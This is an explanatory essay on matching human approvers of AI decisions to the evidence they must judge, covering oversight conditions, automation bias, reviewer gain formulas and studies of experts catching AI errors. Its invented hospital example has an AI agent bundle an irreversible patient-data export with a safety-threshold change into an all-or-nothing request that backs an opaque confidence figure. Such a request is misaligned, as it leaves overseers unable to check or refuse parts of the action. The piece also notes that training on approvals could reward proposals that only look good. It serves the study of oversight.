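# Who should approve which AI decisions: matching human reviewers to the evidence they must judge

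## What it means to approve an AI decision

Approving an AI decision means giving the consent that an AI system's output or action needs before it can take effect. An *AI decision* here is anything the system produces or does that will affect people, money, data or equipment unless someone stops it, such as a refused insurance claim, a payment or a software change. The *approver* is the person who must give this consent. Approval is one form of *human oversight*, which includes all the ways people monitor an AI system and can correct, override or stop it.

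Human approval of AI decisions is common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 AI agents in everyday use. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in steps, for instance by running commands or calling other software. Fifteen of the agents ask a person to approve individual operations as they work, and none relies on a language model alone to decide whether an action is safe. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act also requires human oversight for high-risk systems.

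An approval step can be required and still have very little effect. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which grades agents by how independently they act, notes that if the person approves as a formality, the agent is more autonomous than the policy states. So it matters what the approver is consenting to, when they consent, and how well they can judge it.

### One case or the whole system

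*Case-level* approval applies to a single output or action, such as one denied claim or one software change. *System-level* approval, often called the go/no-go decision, is about whether to deploy the AI system, change it or keep it running.

A hospital may need people to judge both an AI tool's individual results and how the tool is used. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist who thinks the tool has misread a scan overrides it for that patient. A governance committee may restrict the tool to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead may suspend it for the conditions it handles badly.

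Approving a single case requires different evidence from approving the system. The radiologist needs the scan, the patient's circumstances and the training to interpret them. The committee needs results from many patients over weeks or months, because some faults appear only in aggregate, such as unfair treatment of one group or a gradual loss of accuracy (model drift). A hundred correct approvals of individual cases do not amount to approval of the system, because none of the reviewers had to compare the cases. Good average results, in turn, do not establish that the system is right about a particular scan.

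Information still has to pass between the levels. If a radiologist keeps correcting the same mistake, the committee should know. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, goes further in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). It recommends that operators who suspect a systemic fault have "stop-the-line" authority to halt the entire system without fear of reprisal.

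People also move from approving actions to approving the agent without noticing. A user who tires of prompts and clicks "always allow" is now approving the agent, usually with no more evidence than before. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports on agents' work with users' files, and 80 of them involved users who let every action through without a prompt.

### Before, during and after

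When an AI decision requires approval, it does not take effect until the approver consents. In monitoring, the system acts by itself while someone watches and can step in. In review on appeal, someone re-examines a decision that has already taken effect because the person it affected objects.

Companies tend to call it "human in the loop" when a person must approve a decision beforehand and "human on the loop" when a person monitors the system. Cognizant, an IT services company, uses both for its internal agents, its AI chief Babak Hodjat told TechTarget in *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*. People sign off transactions that meet criteria such as legal review. As the company's trust in an agent grows, the agent acts alone and the system flags unusual transactions for a person to inspect.

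A reviewer's ability to prevent harm depends on when they are asked. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes the exchange as notification, not control, if an agent has done something irreversible before it asks. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls for confirmation before high-impact actions. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives an example in which a correct human assessment comes too late to prevent an arrest: police arrest a suspect whom a system has picked out, then release the person after the assessment.

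In an appeal, the person affected may bring facts that no approver had, and the EDPS checklist includes appeal routes that people can easily use. Prior approval takes a lot of time and attention. Wang and colleagues report that one request to a coding agent to reorganise a login module can trigger dozens of prompts, and they describe users turning into "OK-button machines". To reduce the delay, *AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes holding back only the steps that depend on the action awaiting consent, while the agent carries on with the rest.

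### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) set out four conditions for a person in any of these positions to reduce risk. They treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and hold that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person meets all four conditions.

*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives no causal power, and neither does a right to object when everyone ignores objections. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

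An approver has *epistemic access* when they know enough about the system, the case and the effects of intervening to recognise when to intervene. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives an example in which the approver lacks this knowledge. An agent asks permission to run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, and the prompt does not display that code.

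*Self-control* is the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow through. Exhaustion can remove it, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. When one of Uber's self-driving cars fatally hit a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, its safety driver was watching television on her phone, as the EDPS recounts. She had the means to brake and no attention on the road. (One could instead say that she was unwilling to do the job properly. Sterz and colleagues allow that carelessness learned from long uneventful use can count as a failure of self-control or of intention.)

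A person has *fitting intentions* for the role when they want to reduce the risk and weigh the interests of those affected. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and produced debt notices from the discrepancies. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under performance targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. The EDPS attributes the failure to intentions because staff had, in theory, the power and understanding to override the system.

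These conditions come in degrees, and words like "sufficient" and "fitting" leave the required amount to the context. Sterz and colleagues say the vagueness is deliberate, because overseeing a factory robot and overseeing a university admissions tool require different knowledge and different kinds of control. That is reasonable for a definition, but an organisation must still work out how much knowledge is enough for a given approval. They leave competence off the list because they regard it as something that makes the conditions easier to meet, and they doubt that a person without the necessary competence could be effective at all.

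The EDPS restates the list but replaces self-control with "agency", the ability to override the system when appropriate. Agency also covers the case of an official who could override the system but fears the consequences.

Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. On this account, an approver who signs without epistemic access is not morally responsible for the outcome, even if the signature implies otherwise. *AI Agents Under EU Law*, drawing on a legal analysis by Fink, warns that the overseer can become a "liability sponge" who absorbs responsibility for failures they could not realistically have prevented.

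### Automation bias

An approver may have the relevant evidence and the skill to read it, and still defer to the machine. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no warning, despite available evidence to the contrary. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on simulated flying tasks and related decisions, Skitka separates two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid failed to flag it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's instruction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. In one of Skitka's experiments, students followed wrong prompts in about four out of six cases, even though they knew their gauges were always accurate.

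What an agent doesn't flag matters as much as what it advises. An approver who sees only the flagged items can commit an omission error, missing a problem by treating everything else as safe.

Expertise does not remove the problem. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, reports that novices and experts alike show complacency, a close relative of automation bias, when they have competing tasks, and that simple practice does not cure it. Part of the reason may be that, as Sterz and colleagues observe, it is rational to direct attention elsewhere when a system is usually right. The EDPS points out that when a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated.

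### The wrong skill, the wrong role, or no time

A *skill mismatch* exists when the approver lacks the knowledge needed to judge the evidence. For example, a physician with little experience of a disease is less likely to notice when a diagnostic system misdiagnoses it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) explains that organisations usually assign oversight either to *domain experts*, who are trained in the field the decision concerns, or to people trained to spot AI failures. A skill mismatch can arise with either group, because each may lack the other's knowledge.

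A *role mismatch* exists when the approver is skilled in something other than the question being decided, or holds a job that prevents independent judgment. For example, a hospital might ask an experienced radiologist whether a software supplier may store scans abroad, which her skill in reading scans does not help her answer. Sterz and colleagues give an example of the second kind, in which a hiring manager must invite only the best candidates to interview and also correct unfairness in the AI system that ranks them. These duties conflict if the manager can correct the unfairness only by inviting people who look less suitable on paper.

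The labels overlap, since the radiologist also lacks legal knowledge, but they are worth separating because role mismatch is harder to see. The radiologist's credentials are genuine, so anyone checking whether the hospital had put a qualified person in charge would conclude that it had. More training in radiology would not supply the missing legal knowledge, and the hiring manager's conflict would remain after any amount of training.

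An approver with the right skill and the right role can still fail for lack of time or authority, which is a separate problem from either mismatch. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Client advisers could formally override it, but they had excessive workloads, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. The advisers also had too little training, so the case doesn't isolate the effects of time and authority, but training alone would not have given them more hours or permission to disagree.

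The EDPS checklist has separate headings for expertise, authority and time. Under expertise, an institution keeps a record of the competencies each function needs. The heading on time includes a maximum workload per shift. Neglecting these leads to what *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls "fictional human oversight", in which a reviewer takes part in the procedure without the expertise, evidence, time, authority or incentives to exercise control.

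### An invented example: the dose warning

The following hospital, its AI agent and all the figures are invented.

The hospital's prescribing software warns doctors when a dose may be dangerous. At present the warning appears whenever a prescription exceeds the recommended maximum daily dose. The hospital also uses an AI agent to maintain its clinical software. The agent finds that doctors dismiss 92% of the warnings, and it submits a single request with three parts:

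- raise the threshold, so that the warning appears only above 125% of the recommended maximum;
- put the change live at 02:00 that night;
- send the records of 4,000 patients to the software's vendor, which will test the new threshold against past prescriptions.

The request reaches the duty manager at 21:40. She runs the hospital out of hours and has long experience of beds, staffing and equipment failures. Hospital policy gives her the authority to approve or refuse urgent changes. Her screen displays this:

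| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Request | Reduce unnecessary dose warnings |
| Change | `dose_alert_ratio`: 1.00 → 1.25 |
| Expected effect | 38% fewer warnings |
| Go-live | 02:00 tonight |
| Data | 4,000 patient records to vendor test environment, on approval |
| Agent's confidence | 94% |
| Options | Approve all / Reject all |

This is formally a case-level approval, because she is consenting to one request from the agent, but it affects every prescription the hospital's doctors write from 02:00 onwards.

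The screen does not show which drugs or patients would lose warnings, how many of the dismissed warnings doctors were wrong to dismiss, or what the 94% measures. It also does not show whether the records include names, whether the vendor will finish testing before the change goes live, or whether anyone on the night shift could restore the old threshold. The records will leave the hospital as soon as she clicks "Approve all", and she cannot accept one part of the request and refuse the others.

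## What an approver who cannot judge the evidence contributes

The duty manager in the hospital example has the authority to refuse the agent's request, but she cannot tell whether the new dose threshold is safe. How much her decision protects patients depends on how often someone in her position would refuse a bad request and how often they would refuse a good one.

### The gain from a reviewer

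Suppose that an AI system makes many proposals and that a share p of them are wrong. A reviewer's *hit rate*, h, is the share of the wrong proposals that the reviewer rejects. The *false-alarm rate*, f, is the share of the correct proposals that the reviewer rejects. Each wrong approval causes a loss L. Each wrong rejection has a cost C, for example because a patient waits longer or a colleague has to redo the work. Compared with approving everything, the reviewer's average gain per proposal is:

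```
gain = p·h·L − (1 − p)·f·C
```

The first term is the loss the reviewer prevents by rejecting wrong proposals, and the second is the cost of rejecting correct ones. (The reviewer's own time would be a further cost.)

A reviewer who cannot tell wrong proposals from correct ones rejects both at the same rate. Then h = f, and the formula simplifies to:

```
gain = f·[p·L − (1 − p)·C]
```

The expression in brackets is the gain from rejecting everything, and this reviewer obtains a fraction f of it. The best choice of f is therefore zero (approve everything) if the bracket is negative and one (reject everything) if it is positive. So a reviewer who cannot discriminate never beats the better of these two blanket rules, and an organisation can follow either rule without a reviewer.

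Take some invented numbers. An AI system makes 1,000 proposals, of which 5% are wrong, with L = 10 and C = 1.

| Arrangement | Wrong proposals approved | Correct proposals rejected | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 50 | 0 | 500 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 950 | 950 |
| Skilled reviewer (h = 80%, f = 5%) | 10 | 47.5 | 147.5 |
| Unskilled reviewer (h = f = 5%) | 47.5 | 47.5 | 522.5 |

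The two reviewers reject correct proposals equally often. The unskilled reviewer stops 2.5 wrong proposals, which prevents a loss of 25, but also blocks 47.5 correct ones, which causes a loss of 47.5. The organisation would therefore lose 22.5 less with no reviewer than with the unskilled one.

A reviewer with a little skill may still increase the total loss. Review reduces the loss only if h/f is greater than (1 − p)·C/(p·L), which is 1.9 here. A reviewer who rejects 8% of wrong proposals and 5% of correct ones can partly tell them apart, but h/f is only 1.6, so the review adds 7.5 to the total loss.

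Higher stakes can make an unskilled reviewer look useful. If L were 100, approving everything would lose 5,000, and the unskilled reviewer would reduce that to 4,797.5. The loss falls because the reviewer rejects some proposals at random when the system is too dangerous to use. Rejecting everything, which amounts to switching the system off, would lose only 950.

All of this assumes that every wrong approval causes the same loss. Suppose 900 of the proposals have L = 2 and the other 100 have L = 82, so the average is still 10. An approver who cannot spot errors but can recognise the high-loss proposals could reject all 100 of them. That would reject 10% of the wrong proposals and 10% of the correct ones, so h = f, but the total loss would fall from 500 to 185. An approver who can judge only the stakes can therefore still reduce losses. But if the stakes are visible in advance, a written rule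 can sort the proposals just as well.

### Sensitivity and caution

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse oversight with signal detection theory, which describes how people tell a signal from noise. They separate a person's *sensitivity*, or how well they can detect errors, from their *response bias*, or their tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive.

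In the standard version of the theory, each proposal gives the reviewer a stronger or weaker impression that something is wrong, and the reviewer rejects the proposal if that impression passes a threshold. A more cautious reviewer sets a lower threshold, which raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. If the reviewer has zero sensitivity, wrong and correct proposals give the same impressions, so the two rates are equal at any threshold.

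This is why telling an unskilled reviewer to be more careful can backfire. If the unskilled reviewer in the table starts rejecting 20% of everything, the loss rises from 522.5 to 590. More caution would also increase the skilled reviewer's loss. If the impressions follow two normal curves of equal width, as is usually assumed, the same sensitivity would allow a hit rate of 95% with a false-alarm rate of 20%, and the total loss would rise from 147.5 to 215.

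Sensitivity depends on the screen as well as the person. Gaube and colleagues, who also treat monitoring as signal detection, say it succeeds only if the person notices the relevant cues. They list poor interfaces and too little viewing time among the obstacles. The duty manager's screen leaves out the affected drugs. A hospital pharmacist with only that screen could hardly do better than the duty manager, but would know what to ask for.

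A hit rate also requires an agreed definition of "wrong". This is usually straightforward for inaccurate outputs, but as Langer and colleagues point out, someone has to choose a standard of fairness before an output can be judged unfair. Two organisations with different standards could calculate different hit rates from the same reviewer's decisions. Only experiments can supply realistic values for h and f, and researchers have to define "wrong" before they start.

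### Formal authority without information

Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. An approver like the duty manager can have formal authority while a better-informed subordinate has real authority.

Their model has a principal, such as a chief executive, and an agent, who here is a person working for her, such as a division manager. They can carry out one project or none. There are at least three possible projects, which look alike until someone investigates, and doing nothing is worth zero to both people. Her favourite project is worth B to her and his is worth b to him. Their interests partly coincide, so his favourite gives her αB on average and hers gives him βb, where α and β are greater than 0 and at most 1. She learns what every project is worth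 with probability E, and otherwise learns nothing. He does so with probability e. Learning takes effort, which costs her g_P(E) and him g_A(e). If she keeps the right to decide, their payoffs are:

```
principal:  u_P = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g_P(E)
agent:      u_A = E·β·b + (1 − E)·e·b − g_A(e)
```

With probability E, she is informed and picks her own favourite project. With probability (1 − E)·e, only he is informed, and she accepts his proposal. Accepting is rational because her expected benefit from his proposal, αB, is better than nothing, and a project she picked blindly might be disastrous. In this case she rubber-stamps his choice, so he has real authority.

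If she hands the decision to him entirely, her payoff is e·α·B + (1 − e)·E·B − g_P(E). Subtracting this from u_P, with both people's efforts held constant, gives the value of her right to decide, which is E·e·(1 − α)·B. This value is zero when E is zero, however senior she is.

Principals who are overloaded or short of time find it harder to become informed, so they are more likely to be unable to judge the evidence. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they don't get involved until it is finished.

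Replacing the subordinate with an AI system changes several parts of the model, including the reason the principal can safely accept proposals unread. Aghion and Tirole write only about people, so these changes are inferences from their assumptions. With a human subordinate, the principal can accept proposals unread because α is positive, and she can influence α through recruitment, training and career prospects. For an AI system, the equivalent condition is that (1 − p)·C exceeds p·L. With L = 10 and C = 1, this holds only while fewer than 1 in 11 proposals are wrong, so an approver who does not know whether the error rate is 5% or 15% does not know whether approving everything is sensible.

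In the model, a proposal is also a sign that the agent has learned something. An agent who has learned nothing admits it and recommends inaction, because a bad project would hurt him too. But an AI system loses nothing when a patient receives the wrong dose, and it can generate a proposal whether or not its data support one.

The argument for leaving subordinates alone is weaker when the subordinate is an AI system. In Aghion and Tirole's model, close supervision makes an agent put in less effort because his superior is more likely to overrule him. A deployed AI system does not put in less effort because someone rejected its last proposal. But if developers use approvals as training data, they risk rewarding whatever approvers tend to accept, including proposals that only look good.

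An approver may also find it harder to become informed about an AI's work than about a human subordinate's. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes agents greatly increasing the pace and volume of work that people must review. Sterz and colleagues note the irony that organisations often adopt AI hoping it will make better decisions than human experts, then appoint those same experts to oversee it.

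Aghion and Tirole describe a case in which an uninformed principal's authority has some effect. Suppose one project would do her real harm, and the agent has "hard" information, which she can verify without effort once he shows it to her. She can refuse to approve anything until he shows her evidence that rules out the harmful project. The duty manager could similarly refuse to release the patient records until someone shows her a sample file without names in it, which she can check herself. The agent's 94% confidence would not be enough, because she cannot verify it.

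### What a non-expert can go by

An approver who lacks the expertise to judge a proposal might still have good reasons to trust its source. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can justifiably choose between two experts who disagree, without first becoming an expert. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, interests and biases, and past track records. For an AI proposal, some of these are much easier to obtain than others.

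Much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth a novice cannot assess. A novice can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other does not, and may take this as a sign of greater expertise. An approver lacks that sign when there is a single AI proposal and nobody argues against it. An organisation could commission an opposing case, but the approver would have to avoid judging it on style. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are an unreliable sign of knowledge in people, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can produce them. Language models also produce fluent text whether it is right or wrong.

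Asking what the source could have known is often more useful. In one of Goldman's examples, you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone describes the traffic. You have reason to believe the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is blindfolded. An approver without specialist training can check what information an AI system had. The duty manager could ask whether the agent had access to the drug names and the patients' outcomes, or only to a count of dismissed warnings.

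A second opinion adds evidence only if the second person is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Goldman calls someone who is equally likely to agree either way a "non-discriminating reflector". A second AI model built on the same data may come close to this, since it can repeat the first model's mistakes.

The strength of an approval as evidence is the chance that the reviewer approves a correct proposal (1 − f) divided by the chance that they approve a wrong one (1 − h). For the skilled reviewer in the table, this ratio is 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, and the share of wrong proposals falls from 5% before review to about 1.1% of those approved. For the unskilled reviewer the ratio is 1, so 5% of the approved proposals are still wrong. It is therefore a mistake to read "approved by a manager" as a second opinion when the manager could not judge the evidence.

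Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, disputes the general principle behind Goldman's argument, that agreement without independence adds no weight. The approver's case does not depend on this principle, because it assumes that the approver is as likely to accept a wrong proposal as a right one.

A novice can infer from credentials, such as academic degrees and professional accreditation, that other experts were satisfied with someone's training. AI systems can have something comparable, such as an independent evaluation or a regulator's clearance. An approver can reasonably rely on it if it covers the version in use and the kind of case in question. A hospital agent's passing results on coding tests, for example, are not a credential for prescribing.

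An approver who cannot judge the evidence can still find out who ran the tests and who gains if the change goes ahead. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison by Friedberg and colleagues of published studies on cancer drugs. Studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, against 5% for those sponsored by drug companies. A novice could use that difference without understanding oncology. Similarly, an AI system's supplier has sales targets, and the team that installed it may have promised savings.

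Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence, because anyone can later check some claims that only an expert can assess today. His example is the prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130, which people there will be able to confirm by looking up. If someone repeatedly gets such predictions right, a novice can tell that they know something about the subject.

AI systems have an advantage here, since software can log every proposal. But the log also has to include outcomes, and in many cases nobody learns them. If an insurer wrongly refuses a claim and the claimant gives up, the refusal may look like a success. An update to the system can also make earlier results a poor guide to later ones.

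A good track record is mainly an estimate of p. It can justify approving or rejecting everything, and a breakdown by type of case can justify different rules for different types, but it does not show which of today's proposals is wrong. Most of what a novice can legitimately learn about an AI system therefore bears on system-level approval, and someone can collect it once, before deployment, so that each approver does not have to look for it.

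### Accountability, delay, procedure and values

Catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. *Better together*, an article about fairness and oversight in the EU AI Act, identifies two others claimed in the literature. One is that oversight creates accountability by assigning it to natural persons, since AI systems have no legal liability. The other is that people bring empathy and sensitivity to context. An unskilled approver might also slow a decision down or enforce a procedure.

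Accountability changes who answers for a loss but does not by itself reduce the loss. An approver who has the skill to judge a proposal but has been skipping the checks may start doing them. An approver without the skill can respond to the threat of blame only by rejecting more proposals, good and bad alike, which can increase the loss, as in the earlier figures.

The approver may also take the blame for other people's decisions. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced that term for cases in which people hold a human responsible for an automated system's behaviour, even though that human had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system by leaving the nearest human operator with the blame.

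One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off emergency pumps because they believed the system had too much water, when it had too little. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so they inferred it from a different tank that stayed full. Managers had known for weeks about the blockages that started the accident and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it "primarily on human error" in a front-page headline.

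In the fatal Uber crash in Arizona, the safety driver was not watching the road, but Elish also recounts that Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's factory-fitted safety features were off whenever Uber's software was driving. Elish writes that, with those features on, the car could have been expected to stop before hitting the pedestrian. Soon after the crash, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver.

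Elish does not conclude that people should escape responsibility. She considers it reasonable to hold humans accountable, since holding a machine accountable does little for justice or the public good. Her complaint is that "human error" usually means the operator's error and leaves out the designers and managers. Nor is misplaced blame inevitable. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software fault, and blame settled on the manufacturer. The technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had months to work before the story became public. (Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside.)

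The accountability argument still holds if the person held responsible could have acted differently. At the hospital, that would be whoever decided that a duty manager should approve changes to prescribing software. The duty manager can fairly be held responsible for what she was able to check.

A signature can also give false reassurance. Suppose the people who maintain an AI system test it less because they know someone will approve its proposals, and the share of wrong proposals rises from 5% to 6%. The loss per 1,000 proposals is then 617 with the unskilled reviewer, compared with 500 when there was no reviewer and the maintainers were more careful. These figures are also invented, but they illustrate how the mere appearance of human control can do harm. The Straits Times column describes that appearance as potentially more dangerous than a clear absence of control.

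Delay helps when someone uses the time. If the duty manager holds the request until morning, a pharmacist can read and judge it, although a compulsory waiting period would allow the same. Unlike a timer, the manager knows the hospital, so she can tell whether waiting would cause trouble tonight and whom to phone if it would. That is a good reason to give her a third button, "Hold and refer", next to "Approve all" and "Reject all".

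The case for a procedural check is stronger, because it needs less expertise. A careful administrator can confirm that test results are attached, that they belong to this change and that someone on shift can reverse it. Suppose that 10 of the 50 wrong proposals in the example have such a fault, and the administrator finds all 10 without rejecting any correct proposals. The hit rate is then 20%, the false-alarm rate is zero and the loss falls from 500 to 400. The administrator is a skilled reviewer on this narrow question. Software can do some of this checking. The approval record should list what the administrator checked, or colleagues may assume that the review would also have caught the other 40 wrong proposals.

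Empathy and context can also help an approver judge a case. A caseworker who has met a claimant may know about an illness that does not appear in the claimant's file. That knowledge is relevant evidence, so the caseworker can judge at least part of the case even if they know little about AI.

A lack of technical skill matters least in value judgements, such as how many unnecessary interruptions doctors should put up with to prevent one overdose. A pharmacologist can estimate the numbers on both sides, but training in pharmacology does not settle how to weigh them. The same is true of choosing L and C in the formula and of deciding what counts as an unfair output. Patients and managers have a legitimate say in all of these judgements.

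Approvers who cannot judge the evidence still need the facts in a form they can use. The duty manager can see that the change will cut warnings by 38%, but she has no estimate of the overdoses that might follow, so she cannot weigh one against the other. The trade-off is also the same for every prescription the change affects, so a committee that includes patients and pharmacists could decide it once, without anyone having to ask the duty manager at 21:40.

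## How well experts and non-experts catch AI errors

To measure how often reviewers catch AI errors, researchers must know which outputs are wrong, so they plant errors or use questions with settled answers. Most of these experiments show people the AI's answer and then ask for their own, such as a diagnosis, rather than asking them simply to approve or reject the AI's answer.

The results still give usable estimates of hit rates and false-alarm rates. A hit means the AI is wrong and the person ends up right, and a false alarm means the AI is right and the person ends up wrong. This hit rate is a minimum, because some people reject the AI's wrong answer and then give a different wrong answer.

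### Job experience without specific training

Passport offices use face recognition software to catch people who apply under a second name. The software compares the applicant's photograph with those of existing passport holders and returns the most similar faces. A staff member then decides whether any of them is the applicant's. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) used real Australian passport photographs to test how well people make this decision.

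For each applicant, the software picked eight similar faces from a database of more than a million. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the least similar face with an earlier photograph of the applicant. Participants judged 180 lists, with 18 seconds for each to select the applicant or answer that the applicant was not there. A list without the applicant is equivalent to a wrong AI proposal, since all eight suggestions are false.

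| Group | People | Background | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | No training | 47.6% |
| Passport review staff | 24 | 8.2 years in the job on average, little training | 48.1% |
| Facial examiners | 7 | 4.3 years in the job on average, specialist training | 69.1% |

The review staff check about 60 such lists a day at work, yet they did no better than people who had never done it. Their length of service ranged from two months to 26 years and did not predict their accuracy. It did not predict the examiners' accuracy either, although there were only seven examiners, too few to show much.

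*Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) had reported similar findings a year earlier. Passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them and accepted 14% of the fraudulent photographs. In a separate comparison, officers and students were equally inaccurate.

Job experience without specific training therefore did not help with this task. A lack of feedback may be part of the reason. Officers who miss a fraudulent applicant often never find out, whereas examiners discuss their cases with other specialists. White and colleagues cite experiments in which people matched faces better after learning whether they had been right, or when they worked in groups. But they could not tell how much of the examiners' advantage came from training and how much from natural ability. The passport office had no formal selection test at the time,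 though people who were good at the work may have been more likely to stay in it.

Overall accuracy can mislead here. Someone who answered "not there" to every list would have been right half the time, slightly more often than the students or the review staff, and would never have caught a fraud. (Choosing at random among the nine possible answers would have been right about 11% of the time, so the participants did have some ability.)

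The examiners' advantage was in sensitivity rather than caution, as White and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in response bias. When a list contained only strangers, the examiners' error rate was about 25 points lower than the other groups'. When the applicant was in the list, the examiners were less likely to pick the wrong face, but just as likely as the other groups to answer "not there". A passport office that worries mainly about missed fraud would therefore gain less from them than the 21-point gap in accuracy suggests.

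The passport staff's individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%. White and colleagues propose that employers select staff by testing them on the task, because length of service is a poor guide to performance.

The software also made the reviewers' task harder. In an earlier experiment with line-ups of ten faces, people made errors about 30% of the time, compared with more than 50% here. Part of the difference is that the earlier experiment used photographs taken minutes apart, while the passport photographs were taken years apart. But people also did badly on lists that did not contain the applicant, where the age of the earlier photograph cannot matter. White and colleagues suggest that software searching millions of photographs finds more convincing lookalikes than a researcher choosing from a small collection, which would leave reviewers with the errors that are hardest to see.

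Reviewers at work may do even worse, because people in laboratory tests of identity checks miss more mismatches when mismatches are rare. White and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent, whereas 50% of the lists in the experiment contained a match.

### How much medical experience helps

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists saw suggested grades that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

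*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that publishes the study's journal, describes a test of 11 inexperienced, 11 moderately experienced and five very experienced radiologists. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience. All three groups graded about 80% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% for the inexperienced group, 24.8% for the moderately experienced and 45.5% for the very experienced.

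*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared specialists with non-specialists. The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight X-rays with written advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

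Of the radiologists, 28% corrected both pieces of wrong advice and 28% corrected neither. Of the other physicians, 17% corrected both and 42% corrected neither. The radiologists therefore reached the right diagnosis in about 50% of the cases with wrong advice, and the other physicians in about 38%. Gaube and colleagues also report that the radiologists did about 40 points better with accurate advice and the other physicians about 38 points better. These differences can be used to estimate false-alarm rates.

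| Reviewers | Minimum hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms: inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% |
| Mammograms: moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% |
| Mammograms: very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% |
| Chest X-rays: internal and emergency medicine | about 38% | about 25% |
| Chest X-rays: radiologists | about 50% | about 10% |

The inexperienced mammogram readers departed from right and wrong suggestions about equally often, so they seemed almost unable to tell them apart. BI-RADS has several categories, though, so some of them may have rejected a wrong suggestion and then chosen another wrong category. The very experienced readers had more than twice the hit rate and a slightly lower false-alarm rate. As with the facial examiners, the difference was in sensitivity rather than caution.

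In the earlier invented example, review reduced losses only if the reviewers' hit rate was more than 1.9 times their false-alarm rate. That ratio is at least 2.6 for the very experienced mammogram readers and about 5 for the X-ray radiologists. It is only about 1.5 for the internal and emergency physicians, so on this estimate an organisation with the example's costs and error rate would do better without their review.

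These rates would not apply directly to a hospital. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that Dratsch and colleagues measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from AI, and did not test a tool in actual use. The most experienced group also had only five people. The experiment compared correct suggestions with incorrect ones and did not include a condition without suggestions, so it cannot show how many of the 12 mammograms the readers would have graded correctly without help.

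A 2025 experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include readings without AI. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with the AI's marks and once without. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as a suspected aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. The results for those scans depended heavily on experience:

| Experience | Readings rated unremarkable without AI | With a false AI mark |
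|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
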